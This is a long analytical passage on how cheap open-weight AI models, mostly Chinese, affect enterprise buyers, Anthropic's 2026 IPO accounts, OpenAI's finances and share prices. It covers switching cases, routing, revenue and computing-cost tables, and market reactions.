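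Each investor's survey gives first place to the lab that investor has backed. Sampling explains some of the difference, because Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which buy heavily from Anthropic. Timing explains less, since Menlo's survey already had Anthropic ahead in 2025. The gap is smaller in Ramp's payment records. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8 per cent of firms paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI.

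Counts of firms are a poor guide to revenue, however. Kharazian also found that 1 per cent of businesses bring in 80 per cent of the two labs' revenue from Ramp's customers. If a few of those firms changed supplier, it would affect revenue more than if thousands of others did.

So far, firms that try open models seem to use them alongside closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4 per cent of the firms paying for multi-model platforms in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median firm that buys AI. These firms were already keen users of AI, so the figures do not show that open models made them spend more. The figures also do not rule out partial switching, since a firm can keep paying Anthropic while sending it half as much work.

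The average price per million tokens reported by Ramp fell 41 per cent between March and September, to $0.68. Ramp attributes little of this to open models because so few of its customers use them. That inference is weak, because open models can limit what closed labs charge even if few customers switch. Ramp also shows that buyers were moving to cheaper closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and that some companies had made them the default for staff.

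### Lindy and Harvey

Lindy, a start-up of about 25 people that sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, is the best-documented case of a company leaving a closed lab. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had cost the company more than its payroll and that Lindy had moved 100 per cent of its traffic to DeepSeek V4 (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). On the company's engineering blog, however, Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that Lindy moved most of its traffic, that users can still choose Claude Sonnet, and that costs on the moved traffic fell by about 90 per cent.

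According to Škvorc, engineers prepared for the move by replaying real tasks on several models and hosts, and found that the same model scored differently depending on the host. They tuned the prompts until DeepSeek roughly matched the old setup, then switched a small share of users and watched for weeks to see whether usage fell. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed the replayed tests but failed almost immediately with real users.

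Lindy buys DeepSeek's model from a US host, so DeepSeek's price increase in August did not apply to it directly. If the host had raised its prices by the same factor of 2.3 to 4.6, Lindy's bill would have risen from 10 per cent to between 23 and 46 per cent of its old level.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, used to build only on closed models. ChinaTechNews.com, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Harvey trained its own version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 and lets it call Claude Fable 5 when a task looks hard. Harvey reports that for document review, this model gave better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost.

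Harvey has also trained a version of Kimi K3, called Tenet, which completed almost twice as many test tasks as the original, a gain of 9 percentage points. This implies that Tenet still fails about four tasks in five. A task counts as complete only if the model meets every one of about 50 criteria. Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly $500,000 of chip time at SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.34 per chip-hour. That figure excludes payments to the lawyers and data companies that helped prepare the training tasks. Harvey describes Tenet as research that it has not yet put into production.

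Larger companies have mostly switched models only for particular tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters replaced Claude for some document review with a model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. DoorDash's technology chief says it sends simpler work to Kimi, and Coinbase's chief executive says the company halved its AI spending by pushing staff towards Kimi and GLM. These accounts all come from the companies themselves.

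### Routing

Most of these companies now use routing, sending each piece of work to the cheapest model that can do it. At Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, Claude Fable plans a job, open-weight models carry it out, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the result. Carrying out the plan usually takes most of the tokens, so using a cheap model for that step saves the most.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, priced a project to build a web browser from scratch. The whole job cost a little over $10,000 on GPT-5.5. Splitting it between Cursor's own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339, or 87 per cent less. If a share x of the work stays with an expensive model, and a cheap model does the rest at a fraction q of the cost, the bill falls to

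x + (1 − x) × q

of its original size. Suppose Opus costs as much as GPT-5.5 for the same work and Composer costs a tenth as much. The bill then falls to 13 per cent only if Composer does about 96 per cent of the work. Moving half the work would save 45 per cent.

The saving came from Cursor's own model, Composer. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so the cheaper model in the pair was a modified open-weight one unless the test used an older version. Cursor sells Composer, and this was a single project, so other work may save much less. In this case OpenAI would lose the whole $10,000 and Anthropic would gain at most $1,339.

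Routing does not always take work from closed labs, because the cheap model can be one of theirs. A company that has built a router can also replace its cheap model again whenever it finds a lower price.

### Free tokens and cheap subscriptions

Closed labs are giving some customers free tokens to keep them. Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support company Pylon, estimated in July that one vendor had given Pylon about $1.6 million of free tokens in 2026, another $65,000 and a third $10,000. In ChinaTechNews.com's account, he did not name the vendors. If the $1.6 million is valued at list prices and the vendor has a gross margin of 70 per cent, the tokens cost it about $480,000 to produce.

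Subscriptions can work as a discount too. Jon Gordner, chief executive of the software start-up Comment.io, told NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic sell tokens far more cheaply through monthly plans, and he expects to look at Chinese models when that discount ends. Telnyx ran 1,000 agents on plans costing $200 per employee until Anthropic stopped allowing that kind of third-party software on subscriptions. Its chief executive said that paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day, so Telnyx moved most of the work to GLM, even though the list price had not changed.

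A lab can give free tokens to customers who are ready to leave, matching the price cap for them while charging others the full price. List prices therefore overstate what labs charge the customers most likely to switch.

### Why companies stay

The simplest reason not to switch is quality. Gordner said that a cheaper model isn't worth it if Comment.io has to spend two or three more weeks fixing the model's mistakes. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, more than a third of executives preferred closed models, citing how quickly the models improve, a shortage of AI staff and, to the investors' surprise, data security.

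Staff time can be an obstacle to using open models even when they perform well enough. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. The most common answers were infrastructure costs (27 per cent), security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent), while only 17 per cent cited poor performance. Menlo found that only 10 per cent of AI developers adapt models with further training, and 91 per cent of those rely on outside partners to do it.

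Data rules and liability affect regulated companies most. Closed labs usually offer these companies a package of the security audits, health-privacy terms and data-deletion promises they need. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the estimate of $25 billion in unrealised savings, says in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that some companies wrongly believe using an open model makes their data public.

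A model's Chinese origin is a separate obstacle to switching. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, by Jiang, describes a 2025 Artificial Analysis survey of more than 1,000 users, in which 71 per cent of US respondents were open to Chinese models, but more than half would use them only on servers outside China. Hosting a model in the US keeps the data out of China but doesn't rule out hidden flaws in the model. A Gartner analyst warned that companies that disclose using a Chinese model invite suspicion and resistance from their customers' purchasing departments.

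### Legal limits and the proposed ban

As of September 2026, no US law stopped private companies from running downloaded Chinese models. Mozilla reported that month that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. Texas and Australia did ban DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Around the same time, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the order applied to the company's own service, not to copies of its weights on other servers.

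The debate over a ban continued through July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Start-ups opposed restrictions, and large companies including Nvidia and Microsoft signed the letter supporting open weights. Supporters of a ban said it would help keep the US ahead in AI, while critics asked whether it would mainly protect a few closed labs. Congress was investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models, which may deter other companies from using them even without a law.

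A ban on Chinese models would have removed most of the competition that open weights provide in the US. In Menlo's survey, 89 per cent of US companies' spending on open models went to Chinese models, including 61 per cent to Kimi, while 7 per cent went to Meta's Llama. The American models Muse Spark Open and Ergo have come out since. On Raschka's measure, a buyer restricted to American open weights in December would have been almost twice as far behind the closed labs as one who could use any open model.

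Commercial terms can limit access even where no law does. In July, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services did not offer the leading Chinese open-weight models, so companies that buy only through those clouds could not get them. Nolan, citing Reuters, reports that by late August Moonshot was negotiating with all three and wanted up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3.

### Successes, failures and returns

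Companies that switch successfully have good reasons to say so. Reporting savings of millions reassures investors and attracts engineers, and Škvorc's post ends with a recruitment notice. Cursor and Harvey sell the models or tools they describe. A company that annoyed its users and switched back gains little by announcing it. PwC's chief AI engineer, who sees many companies, was more cautious, and said in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that clients often asked about open-weight models but were not using them at scale.

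Companies that use Chinese models also often avoid saying so, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Published cases therefore probably understate how many firms use these models and make switching look more successful than it usually is.

Named companies that returned to a closed lab are hard to find. The nearest example is Lindy, whose trial of Kimi K2.5 failed but which still moved to DeepSeek. In Mozilla's survey, developers who had given up on open models complained of operational problems more often than current users did, but were about as likely to mention cost and compliance. An earlier Menlo survey, reported by BigDATAwire in mid-2025, found that open models' share of companies' workloads had fallen from 19 to 13 per cent in six months as closed models pulled ahead. It also found that only 11 per cent of teams had changed supplier in the previous year.

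Crivello said Lindy would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Lindy's savings on the traffic it moved are about 90 per cent, so the cut would have to be very large.

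## Company accounts and share prices: what happened to revenue

Lindy moved most of its traffic away from Anthropic, and by the summer of 2026 many larger companies were also moving some work to cheaper models. Anthropic's revenue that summer was still 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The figures are public because Anthropic had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

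### Anthropic's results by quarter

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October with accounts up to June, and added the third quarter on 2 November. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that no auditor had checked the 2026 figures. The table combines Rijo's figures with those in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The revenue for December 2025, the computing costs for March and June 2026 and the operating result for March are calculated from the published totals and ratios.

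| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure cost | Revenue ÷ that cost | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.38 | | | | |
| December 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | | | |
| March 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | about 3.4 | about 1.40 | −1.67 |
| June 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | about 5.6 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| September 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 9.86 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

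The slowdown looks sharper in percentages than in dollars. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the June quarter and by $5.4 billion in the September quarter, so the increase shrank by about a fifth. Growth was 48 per cent at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table, so one slower quarter does not establish a trend.

Anthropic attributed the $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the operating margin before share-based pay and charitable charges fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

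The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of how the business performed, because $21.9 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that Anthropic had sold to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so they become more valuable when the shares do, and accounting rules make Anthropic record that increase as a loss. The business itself brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year.

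### Why the ratio of revenue to computing cost is not a gross margin

Computing took 58 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, up from 48 cents in the June quarter. Anthropic's gross margin can't be calculated from these figures alone, so it was not necessarily 42 per cent in the September quarter. Gross margin counts only the cost of producing what customers bought, and Sacra points out that the computing total also includes other spending, such as training new models. Calculating the margin would require knowing how Anthropic divides its computing between serving customers and other uses.

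| Share of computing spent on serving customers | Implied gross margin, September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| Three quarters | 56% |
| Half | 71% |
| A third | 81% |

Other costs of serving customers, such as support staff, would lower these margins somewhat. SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's inference margin at about 70 per cent, which would fit if roughly half of the computing were used to serve customers.

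The ratio can also fall without any change in what Anthropic earns per token, either because it trains more or because it pays more for chips. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy at a premium (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). The $5.0 billion of short-term computing was about half of the quarter's total. At the June quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less. If it had bought no short-term capacity in June, a premium of about 50 per cent over long-term prices would explain the whole fall in the ratio. Anthropic says short-term capacity costs "significantly more" but gives no percentage.

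A chip shortage alone could account for the drop. Falling prices had a smaller effect. Without Anthropic's price cuts, the ratio would have been about 1.78, still well below June's 2.08.

### Why growth slowed

If revenue had grown by 144 per cent again, it would have reached $28.2 billion, $11.3 billion more than Anthropic earned. No company grows that fast for long, so nobody should have expected this, but the gap helps show how much each explanation could account for.

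Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52 per cent, so they account for about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell. This estimate is the most direct measure in the accounts of how competition affected Anthropic's prices, but it doesn't distinguish between pressure from open-weight models and pressure from OpenAI and Google. It also predates Anthropic's price cut in November.

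Company accounts do not record the usage that closed labs lost to open-weight models. Menlo's September survey, which found that open models handled 19 per cent of US companies' tokens, gives a rough upper limit on the lost revenue. If buyers had sent all that work to closed models at closed prices, closed labs would have earned about 23 per cent more from those companies. Applying that percentage to all of Anthropic's revenue gives $3.9 billion, a third of the gap. The true figure must be much lower, because many buyers would not have bought the same tokens at five times the price, and because open models already handled much of this work in the June quarter.

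**Stronger closed rivals.** The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) gives this explanation the most weight in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, the impressive quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and trouble caused by Fable's data-retention terms. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Open-weight models played no part in that loss. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter would be the best test of this explanation, since a strong rise as Anthropic slowed would support it.

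The $5.0 billion is good evidence that demand exceeded Anthropic's plans, because a company short of customers would be unlikely to pay a premium for extra chips. This doesn't prove that Anthropic turned customers away, and some of the chips may have gone to research.

Mowshowitz mentions claims that people use AI less in the third quarter. The previous year shows little sign of this, as Anthropic's revenue was higher between July and September ($1.38 billion) than in the whole first half ($1.16 billion). A seasonal lull should also have ended in the autumn, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but it had not done so by October. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 23 per cent, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

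Government action also affected sales. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the prospectus, reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and that Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions. The suspension makes third-quarter growth look stronger than it should if most of the lost sales fell in June, but weaker if access stayed suspended well into July.

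The accounts can thus show the effect of price cuts separately from everything else and give a partial view of capacity. They don't show whether a customer moved work to Kimi or to GPT, because Anthropic sells fewer tokens in either case.

### Large customers and small ones

According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21 per cent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 per cent in the first half. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, their spending grew by around 6 per cent, from about $3.4 billion in the second quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while all other customers' spending grew by about 64 per cent.

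This calculation is uncertain. Rounding in the percentages would allow a range from a slight fall to growth of about 14 per cent, the share may have changed between the first two quarters, and the five largest customers may not be the same companies throughout. The result still fits the theory, in which the price cap is lowest for the heaviest users. Those users can also negotiate the largest discounts.

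Smaller customers show no such pattern. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, including those who left or cut back. The revenue lost through departures like Lindy's was tiny compared with the added spending of customers who stayed. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they provided 74 per cent of revenue.

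### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic relies on mostly short-term revenue to cover increasingly long-term costs. Usage-based sales made up 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and most of those customers can stop buying at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet recorded. It had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

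| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payable in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Expected before 2031 | $447.5 billion |
| Expected between 2031 and 2045 | nearly all of the rest |
| Anthropic can end, or still conditional | about $213.8 billion |

The last figure comes from AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor note. It overlaps with the other rows and leaves about $680 billion that looks firm. According to Deutscher, leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of the total, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. Google's share includes at least $121.3 billion for its cloud.

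At the September quarter's rate, Anthropic's computing cost is $39.5 billion a year. The $69.8 billion payable in the next 12 months is 1.8 times that. If Anthropic recorded all of it as computing cost in that year, it would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep revenue at 1.72 times computing cost, which is about 50% more than its October rate. It will probably need less, because some of the money will buy equipment and buildings, whose cost Anthropic will record over many years. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale.

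Because of these commitments, price competition is a bigger risk to Anthropic than it appears from its current margins. A company that rents chips by the month can cut its costs when prices fall, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its capacity and would need lower prices to bring in enough extra use to fill it. Anthropic expects its dedicated data centres to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which would improve its margins if there is enough demand.

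### What closed labs and their critics say

US companies that sell shares have to list the risks to their business. Shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers write these lists broadly. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it likely.

Zhou's summary presents the threat from cheaper rivals mainly as copying. Anthropic warns investors that others have tried to distil its models, meaning to train a new model on an existing model's answers, and that this could let competitors launch similar products at lower cost and without its safety controls. It also warns that US export controls affect the supply and price of computing, and that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. It argues that stricter AI rules in Western countries could let rivals elsewhere move faster. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus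 as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting data from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and agent work. OpenAI had earlier complained of similar campaigns. Taboga describes the claims as contested and notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

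Both sides have money at stake. If regulators and customers accept the charge, closed labs gain an argument for restricting Chinese models and a reason to tell investors that open-weight progress depends on closed labs. Moonshot was preparing its own share sale in July, so it has a strong reason not to admit copying.

Taboga also gives a reason to doubt that copying alone can close the gap. A model that has only imitated another knows what to do in situations the original reached, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

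1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the chance of an error is 1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent over 10 steps and 63 per cent over 100. Copying should therefore work much better for short answers than for long agent tasks. Labs can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Yet when Moonshot released K3, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either copying works better than the formula implies, or Moonshot did much of the training itself. Either way, closed labs can't count on secrecy to keep their lead.

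OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been more conciliatory about prices. He called companies' worries about AI costs "fair criticism", according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), and OpenAI cut its prices the following month. Most US AI labs also signed the July letter supporting open weights, according to Taboga, so closed labs do not all oppose downloadable models.

Customers and commentators made stronger predictions before the third-quarter accounts came out. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)). An early investor in Anthropic called customers' growing attention to their Claude bills a risk worth watching. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize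 Them* (2026) argued in August that a lab has only months to earn back the cost of a model before rivals give away a similar one.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) took the opposite view, arguing that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software testing and compliance work that swapping the model would not dislodge it, even though any lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months. Revenue growth of 47 per cent in a quarter fits this view better than Rogers' so far, though the apparent stall among Anthropic's five largest customers is better explained by Rogers' view.

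### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's most recent audited accounts are for 2025. OpenAI did not file them, but the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Further charges, probably for the rising value of its convertible securities, brought the net loss to $60.4 billion.

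OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that January, but this doesn't show that R1 caused the loss, since most of the money went on computing that OpenAI chose to buy. About half of its spending went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder. Anthropic was in a similar position at the time, with computing costs of $4.4 billion against revenue of $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A year later its operating costs were only 3 per cent above its revenue. OpenAI may have improved as much, but its audited figures end too early to show whether it did.

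The two labs' revenue figures may also not be directly comparable. Both labs sell partly through cloud companies, and a lab can record either the customer's whole payment or only what remains after the cloud company takes its share. Cape Fear Advisors expected this choice to matter for Anthropic's figures.

The table marks how far a reader can rely on each number.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
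| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Filed with the SEC, as part of audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, September 2026 quarter | $17.0 billion | Filed, not audited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $80 billion | Sacra's estimate |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, leaked, not filed |
| OpenAI's operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Audited, leaked, not filed |
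| OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5 products | about 30% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, June 2026 | $0.3 billion | Press report |

### Whether giving weights away pays

Moonshot's $300 million is tiny compared with the closed labs' revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was earning more than 200 times as much by July. Moonshot's revenue has probably grown considerably since, because the figure predates K3. Moonshot sold K3 at a much higher price than earlier open models, and it drew more customers than the company could serve.

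The developer of even a popular open model receives only part of what users pay, because hosts collect much of the money. In Menlo's September survey, Moonshot's Kimi accounted for 61 per cent of US companies' spending on open models, or about 2.4 per cent of their spending on all models. If every host paid the 30 per cent share that Moonshot was seeking from the large clouds, and none of the buyers used Moonshot's own service, Moonshot would receive about 0.7 per cent of US companies' spending on models. Anthropic's share of their API spending was 55 per cent.

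Investors still valued Moonshot highly. Taboga cites reports that it was seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion, or 100 times its June revenue. That price reflects what investors hope it will earn later. It is impossible to tell from one company whether publishing K3 led to this valuation, because the publicity came as much from the model's quality as from the open weights.

Companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Nvidia don't have to make money from open-weight models, because they can earn it from cloud services or chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Nvidia's cheap open models could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Open-weight developers that only sell models might run out of money, but several of the others can afford to lose money on models for years, so closed labs can't rely on these competitors going away.

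### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices can indicate how investors expected a model release to affect future profits. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. For R1, he measured between the closes on 24 and 27 January, because the market reacted a few days after the release. For K3, he measured from 15 to 17 July.

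| | Around DeepSeek R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | 0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | 2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Futures on Anthropic | none | −1.8% |
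| Futures on OpenAI | none | −5.0% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after each release, but different companies had the largest losses. Taboga attributes the difference to the news in each release.

DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's base model at $5.6 million, and a later paper put the reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. These figures left out earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for other leading models were far higher, such as $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. If a lab could build a leading model for so little, companies would need fewer chips than investors had assumed, so investors sold shares in chipmakers.

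K3 came with no such claim, and its price was close to that of the leading closed models. Investors learned mainly that one more company could sell a model of that quality. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 was released, so Zhipu had the most to lose. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but their shares fell little or rose, which Taboga attributes to their other businesses. He makes the same argument about the large US companies, since a rival's weights do not replace their distribution and customer relationships.

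Taboga presents these findings as description, not proof of cause, for several reasons. Both periods fell during earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also marking down chip shares generally, and the war between the US and Iran was escalating again. The exact start and end dates of the periods are a matter of judgement. The Anthropic and OpenAI futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges with few participants, so their prices are less reliable than those of ordinary shares.

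Subtracting the Nasdaq 100's movement gives a rough correction for the general market. On this measure, Nvidia fell 14 percentage points around R1 and 1.5 around K3. In July, OpenAI's futures fell about 2 points more than the index, and Anthropic's fell about 1 point less. On this evidence, K3 did not lower investors' valuation of Anthropic, and its effect on OpenAI was small enough to be noise. Zhipu's 35 per cent fall was far too large for the general market to explain.

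### How revenue compared with the fears

Investors in the R1 sell-off feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Demand has not fallen, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since. This doesn't quite prove that investors were wrong to sell, since a share price reflects expected profits many years ahead.

K3 raised the fear of another supplier at the same price, but the damage to the leading closed labs seems modest so far. K3 came out two weeks into a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts that quarter came to about 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned. The closed labs also responded quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index.

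The fear looks better founded for Zhipu, at least in the US, where by September companies were spending more on Kimi than on all other open models combined. But Zhipu was still competing that month, when Artificial Analysis listed it among the labs whose models scored highest for their cost. Its revenue since July would show whether investors overreacted.

Anthropic's investors seem to have reacted more to its growth than to any rival's model. Mowshowitz estimates that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 per cent when its preliminary third-quarter revenue came out, more than twice the fall in its futures around K3. Investors' confidence had recovered by the time of the share sale. On 17 November, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but it sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November,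 which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The shares closed that day at just over $97, still 17 per cent above the sale price, although US share indexes had sunk to their lowest in seven months (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By then buyers had read the accounts and knew about K3, the price cuts and the operating loss. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, or about 22 times its annualised revenue in October. Investors who pay that much expect years of rapid growth, so open-weight models could cost shareholders a great deal by slowing Anthropic's growth, even if its revenue never fell.
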